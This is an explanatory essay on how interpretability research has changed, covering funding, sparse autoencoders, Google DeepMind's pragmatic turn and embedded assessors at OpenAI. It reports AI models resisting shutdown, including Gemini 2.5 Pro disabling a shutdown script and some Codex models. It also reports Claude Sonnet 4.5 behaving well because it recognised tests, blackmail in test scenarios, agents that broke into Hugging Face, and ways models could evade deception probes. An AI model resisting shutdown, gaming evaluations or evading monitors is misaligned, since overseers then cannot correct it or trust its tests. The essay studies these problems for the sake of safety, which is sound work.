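Skilled people are more expensive. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, an average Alignment Project grant pays for four and a half years of one person's work. Goodfire had to modify software to collect the Kimi activations at that speed, and a small university group may have nobody who can do that.

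Academic grants don't buy access to the parameters of closed models, so academics often study small open models such as Pythia and GPT-2 without knowing whether their findings will hold for larger ones. Anyone can download these open models and check the work.

### Whether commercial success starves the field

Interpretability may lack money and people if developers put output quality first, and there is some evidence that it does. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but says it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. A researcher who could work on either interpretability or better outputs may earn far more at a company, which can then decide what they work on.

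But commercial success also pays for the research. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's stake at about $500 million in November 2025. They have moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large gains go to philanthropy. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to grow sixfold in two years, so the field is not short of money in absolute terms.

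Interpretability research could receive much more money. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Donors have not promised any of this specifically to interpretability, and global health and animal welfare groups also hope for a share. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, by which time developers will probably have released several more models.

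Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If AI shares collapsed, funding for such work could shrink while millions of people kept using the models.

The source of funding can also affect which questions researchers ask. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) includes a warning that nonprofits may reorient themselves towards the new wealth. An interpretability group could do so without abandoning its interests, for example by describing its next project as deception detection, but it might then have to spend most of its time on that.

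## How the aims of interpretability research have changed

Since the late 2010s, interpretability researchers have moved from explaining the mistakes of image classifiers to trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and many now have less ambitious goals. Some of these changes were responses to experiments, and others were responses to new kinds of model or the needs of funders and companies.

### From classifiers to dictionaries

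In 2019, researchers wanted to know which parts of an image a classifier relied on, so they could find its faults before anyone used it. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a method, developed with Google, for mapping the patterns that a network's neurons represent together. A map for frying pans and woks showed that the network treated noodles as evidence for a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan made the network label it a wok 45 percent of the time.

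Researchers then became more ambitious as they found neurons they could interpret. By 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had found neurons in image models that detected cars or wheels, and could trace the connections between them. The car detector that Amodei describes checks for wheels at the bottom of the car. If people could understand a few of these circuits of connected neurons, they might eventually understand a whole network, much as a programmer can reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

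Language models made this much harder. When Olah and Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, their group turned to language and found that most neurons looked polysemantic. They attributed this to superposition, which Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, said the field had to resolve before it could pursue its larger hopes. Later that year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. In 2024, the company found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

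Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the optimism of this period, when the field received tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimism that followed in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, and using the maps to detect lies generally worked less well than simpler methods.

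### A review and a deadline

In January 2025, about 30 researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities published a review, commissioned by Schmidt Sciences, of the field's open problems. They wrote that mechanistic interpretability aims to understand a network's computations in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. They thought the methods needed both conceptual and practical improvement, and that researchers still had to work out how to apply them to particular goals.

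People who agreed on that list could still disagree about where to start. Neel Nanda was one of the reviewers, and by the end of the year his team at Google DeepMind had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering. Another reviewer, Tom McGrath of Goodfire, later proposed using interpretability to control training. Schmidt Sciences also narrowed its focus, and its 2026 call for interpretability research funded only work on deception.

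In April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability had to advance before the arrival of AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. He wanted a kind of brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems and scan it again, as doctors use MRI scans before and after treatment.

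Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei bet that a true "MRI for AI" would take 5 to 10 years, arriving between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features found so far were at most 3 percent of them.

To gain time, Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field and the United States to restrict chip exports to China. He argued that the restrictions could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. On his dates, powerful AI could arrive at the end of 2027 and the MRI in the spring of 2030, in which case even a two-year delay would end a few months too early.

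He also had a commercial motive, because Anthropic planned to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for their decisions. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in their own research. With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic's tools have helped find particular faults in its models. Showing that they would detect most problems is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to compare their findings with.

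Nanda was just as worried about running out of time but drew a different conclusion. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy AI at or above human level. He had once given the field a low chance of having a very large impact, and now gave it a high chance of having a moderate one. He argued that detecting deceptive models with moderate reliability would still be very useful if developers combined it with other safeguards.

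### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team had changed its strategy to one it called "pragmatic interpretability". The team would now work directly on problems that might prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from turning out well. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

Disappointing results were one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It made progress, but while a perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would allow researchers to do. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on practical problems, such as detecting harmful requests, where SAEs mostly did worse than simpler tools. It also saw no sign that models designed to be readable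 would become cheap enough to compete with frontier models.

Another reason was that the models had become more interesting to study. Before 2025, the concern that models might behave differently when they recognise a test was largely theoretical. By the end of that year, researchers could study this behaviour in commercial models, along with cheating on tasks and resisting shutdown. They had also become better at making "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can check whether a method detects it. But most existing techniques worked poorly on the long reasoning and tool use of the newest models.

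The team now tests its progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal that researchers can't yet test directly. The team calls such a goal a "North Star". Its examples include these:

| Reason for the work | Goal | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need to know how safe future models are | Stop models from acting differently during tests | Find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour |
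| An AI might secretly work against its developers | Discover hidden goals in powerful systems | Give a model a hidden goal and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| An AI might lie to its users | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that models already tell, such as denying that they faked a test |
| Training data can contain misleading cues that nobody can remove | Control what a model learns from such data | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model from learning it |

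Success on a proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are approaching the goal. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how the task could differ from the goal, and to change the task if it stops being a good measure of progress.

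Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team wants them to set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that could prove them wrong. In one project, researchers compared the predictions of a reasoning model with those of the base model it came from. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was fairly good at reconsidering too, so it seemed to have the ability but not to use it at the right points.

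The researchers tested the idea by letting the base model write the text and using the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should reconsider. At those points, a steering vector pushed the base model to do so. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If the researchers had been wrong about what the base model lacked, this occasional help should have improved its performance only a little.

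### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it in September 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tests to find out how the model would behave if it thought the situation was real.

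Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to weaken this recognition. In its simplest form, such a vector is the difference between a model's activations on two prompts:

v = h(test) − h(real)

h′ = h − α × v

One prompt reads like a test and the other like real use. As the model processes a new prompt, the program subtracts the vector v, scaled by α, from each activation h. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8 percent of the time.

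The tests are highly artificial, so that figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Subtracting the vector might also have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. If the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with the one for "I should behave well", subtracting the first also weakens the second. Google DeepMind doubts that this explains the result but considers it an important possibility to check. One check would be to subtract the vector in situations the model already takes to be real. If the vector affects only the recognition of tests, the model's behaviour there should not get much worse.

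The result also depended on the choice of vector. According to Google DeepMind, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to commit blackmail in a test scenario. The researchers therefore had to experiment further to find out what was happening. Picking the vector that produced the most blackmail would not have worked, because that method would have selected a vector that makes any model behave badly.

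Google DeepMind sees the audit as showing how much researchers can do with partial understanding. Nobody had explained how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, but researchers used the vector to expose a serious weakness in the evidence for the model's safety. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them. The team concedes that the audit used the model's internals mainly to control it rather than to understand it, but now counts such work as part of its job, along with methods that explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it.

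### Trying simple methods first

Google DeepMind's rule of "method minimalism" is to try simple methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning or training a probe, before developing complicated ones. The team had followed this rule when it investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

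The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that the model seemed confused. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. When they also told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team never needed the more elaborate interpretability techniques, which Nanda admitted to Wiblin was slightly embarrassing.

Changing the prompt was important because the written reasoning alone could have been misleading. A model acting out of self-preservation might have written that it was only trying to finish its work, but a clearer instruction would have been less likely to stop it from resisting shutdown. The explanation may not apply to other models. Google DeepMind notes that the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. Google DeepMind's team could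 not investigate these models because they are closed.

### Whether measurable tasks crowd out understanding

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers will stop trying to understand models if they can show progress only by improving a score. Looking inside a network takes more work than changing a prompt, but this approach judges both by their results on the same task. Researchers might drop a project that reveals how a model represents time because a better prompt scores higher, yet keep a probe that detects lies even though nobody knows what it is detecting.

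Some discoveries also have no obvious use at first. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the practical effects of a theory they had not yet invented, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team expects researchers to do too much of it, because many enjoy it most.

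Its more direct reply is that a proxy task can measure understanding. In the hidden-goal exercise, for example, researchers succeed by identifying the model's goal. Researchers can also test an explanation by making a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong. Nanda and colleagues claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and it did.

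This answers much of the objection, but people can sometimes pass a test of understanding without understanding much. In the hidden-goal exercise, a small part of the available data was obviously suspicious training documents. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some solutions were in effect a sophisticated search for those documents, which might not exist for a real model. The refusal experiment shows where to intervene, but it doesn't explain how the model decides that a request is harmful. So whether proxy tasks crowd out understanding depends on which tasks a team chooses and whether it keeps investigating after it passes them.

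### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on 5 December 2025. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives only a little information and the results can mislead. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding could be especially useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it is honest or because it expects to be tested.

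Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons might stop working in a new kind of model without warning, just as someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works cannot tell when the fix will fail.

Gao thinks the ambitious approach has measurable goals, because researchers can test explanations of features and circuits by intervening in the model. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time. Gao admits this creates a poor incentive, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an earlier result that passed a weaker one.

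As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's weight-sparse models with a circuit that researchers published in 2022. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers left the MLP layers unexplained. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained its models to be readable, while the older circuit came from an ordinary model. He hopes to build an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, from 2018, and to use what he learns from it to build one at the level of GPT-2.

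A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because answering even one question with certainty would require checking that no hidden structure anywhere in the network might change the answer. The commenter sees little difference between settling for good but incomplete arguments and taking the pragmatic approach. This is a strong objection to complete understanding as a goal, but it doesn't rule out Gao's approach, since a readable GPT-1 could be useful even if nobody ever fully understands a frontier model.

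### New ambitions in October 2026

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 gave the ambitious approach its biggest boost since the first SAE results. He argued that most neurons in large models are already readable, so researchers can study networks directly instead of untangling them first. He also suggested, in passages quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, that mapping an entire network may be easier than understanding only its most important parts. A researcher who looks directly for "deception" starts with a vague concept and many unexplained neurons, whereas a nearly complete map might show that "deception" consists of several different mechanisms.

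He calls the idea that this might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative". In a post reproduced in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, he sounds more confident, predicting that "ambitious interpretability will be solved by the time we need it most". His prediction assumes that AI systems will do much of the research themselves and keep improving.

Nanda saw no reason to change the big picture. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI employees from outside the field were far more excited than interpretability researchers, including Gao. The researchers could still be wrong, since they have years invested in other methods. But Gao is hardly biased against ambitious interpretability, so his lukewarm response deserves some weight.

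Researchers also have some reason to be cautious about relying on AI agents to do research. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. Those agents were reviewing records of events, however, and interpreting neurons may be easier to automate because researchers can test each description against the network.

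### Shaping what a model learns

Earlier in 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability while a model is still learning. In it, McGrath describes ordinary training as an expensive process of guessing and checking. Developers choose the data, train the model, test it and try again if they dislike the result. With "intentional design", they would examine what the model is about to learn from each example and decide which lessons to keep.

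Suppose the training data contain correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate. The model would learn to do mathematics and to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire gives each SAE feature i a score:

s_i = average over tokens of [ z_i × (d_i · g) ]

Here z_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's activations. A score far from zero means that the example strongly affects that feature. The scores showed that the pirate text affected features for mathematics and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

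If a developer doesn't want the pirate speech, the obvious remedy is to remove that direction from each update:

g′ = g − (g · d) × d

where d has length 1. But the data still reward talking like a pirate, so the model finds another way to represent it. McGrath says that other algorithms can avoid this problem by not fighting against what training is trying to teach. So far they work mainly on fairly simple behaviours.

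Research on "emergent misalignment" made this work more urgent by showing that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly much more generally, which developers may not foresee from reading the data. Goodfire also had a business reason to work on training, because a company may pay more for a better model than for an explanation of the one it has. In 2025, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had already listed intentional design among the uses of interpretability in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*.

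The main worry is that training a model to score better on a measurement makes the measurement unreliable. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers and a probe detects 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the probe will detect no deception, although 10 deceptive answers remain. The model may also learn to deceive in new ways that the probe misses. Google accidentally penalized talk of cheating, which had a similar effect.

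Goodfire tried to avoid this when it used a probe to reduce hallucinations. It ran the model's answers through a frozen copy of the model and based the reward on the probe's readings of the copy's activations. The model in training could therefore increase its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by disguising its own activations. The method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but a model could still learn to write false statements that the probe classifies as true when applied to the frozen copy. It is also easier to check whether a statement is false than whether a model intends to deceive.

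Amodei wants to use interpretability as an independent check on a model after training, but the check would be less independent if developers had already used the same tools to train the model. Goodfire suggests keeping some tools for training and others for testing. SAEs and transcoders need little enough compute to run throughout training, while AI agents could spend much longer examining the finished model. But if all the tools depend on the same assumption about how a network stores concepts, a model that learns to evade one might evade the others too. McGrath acknowledges this limit and says developers would need to test any solution extensively before using it on a frontier model.

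### Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI

Goodfire's researchers will soon be able to apply some of these ideas as embedded assessors at OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the tasks of Goodfire and the three other organisations. OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face breach and had promised independent assessments in an agreement with the White House. ITPro reports that California was also suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control.

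| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Only Goodfire's task is mainly to look inside models. Transluce also does interpretability research, and its founders Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann worked with Arora and colleagues on neuron circuits. But at OpenAI, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

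The independence of the assessments is doubtful. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate, and finds Goodfire's promised "deep access" especially vague. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

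thezvi thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An outside assessor would normally tell the public whether a model is safe, while Goodfire's job is partly to help make it safe. The work could still be valuable, and it gives Goodfire a chance to test its methods on some of the most capable models in existence.

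### Failed experiments and commercial pressure

Google DeepMind denies that its team turned to practical work to prove its worth to Google, and says the team has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Its members would have reason to say this even if it were untrue, but the aims of researchers at other companies make it believable. Gao was working at OpenAI, under at least as much commercial pressure, when he defended full understanding as a goal. Cammarata made the most ambitious claims of 2026 at a startup that depends on investors and paying customers. If commercial pressure alone determined researchers' aims, these groups should have moved in the same direction.

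Failed experiments explain why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority better than commercial pressure does, because a university with no products to sell would have had the same reason to lose interest. But the failures did not prove that full understanding was impossible. The team says that more time and investment might have worked, so it also needed a reason not to wait for better results.

Developers' emphasis on better outputs was a large part of that reason. Nanda expected competition to push developers to deploy very capable systems before anyone could understand them, and his team favors research that could pay off within two to five years. The team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so the expected arrival of AGI can't fully explain this preference. With another 20 years, however, it could have kept more people on ambitious work. Few people were available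 for either approach. Ho guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world.

The same emphasis also changed what researchers had to explain. To improve models' answers, developers trained them to reason at length and use tools. This made methods designed for a single next-token prediction less useful. But the more capable models also labelled neurons and ran experiments for researchers, and Cammarata could hardly have examined so many neurons without this help. Commercial progress therefore contributed both to the retreat from full understanding in 2025 and to the renewed hopes for it in 2026.

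Failed experiments were probably the larger cause of Google DeepMind's change of strategy, and competition made the team less willing to wait. Commercial needs played a larger part in intentional design, and a security breach and political pressure led OpenAI to invite assessors. The turn to SAEs followed from the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and had little to do with any of these causes. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence for this belief, their mistake sent much of the field in the wrong direction for several years.
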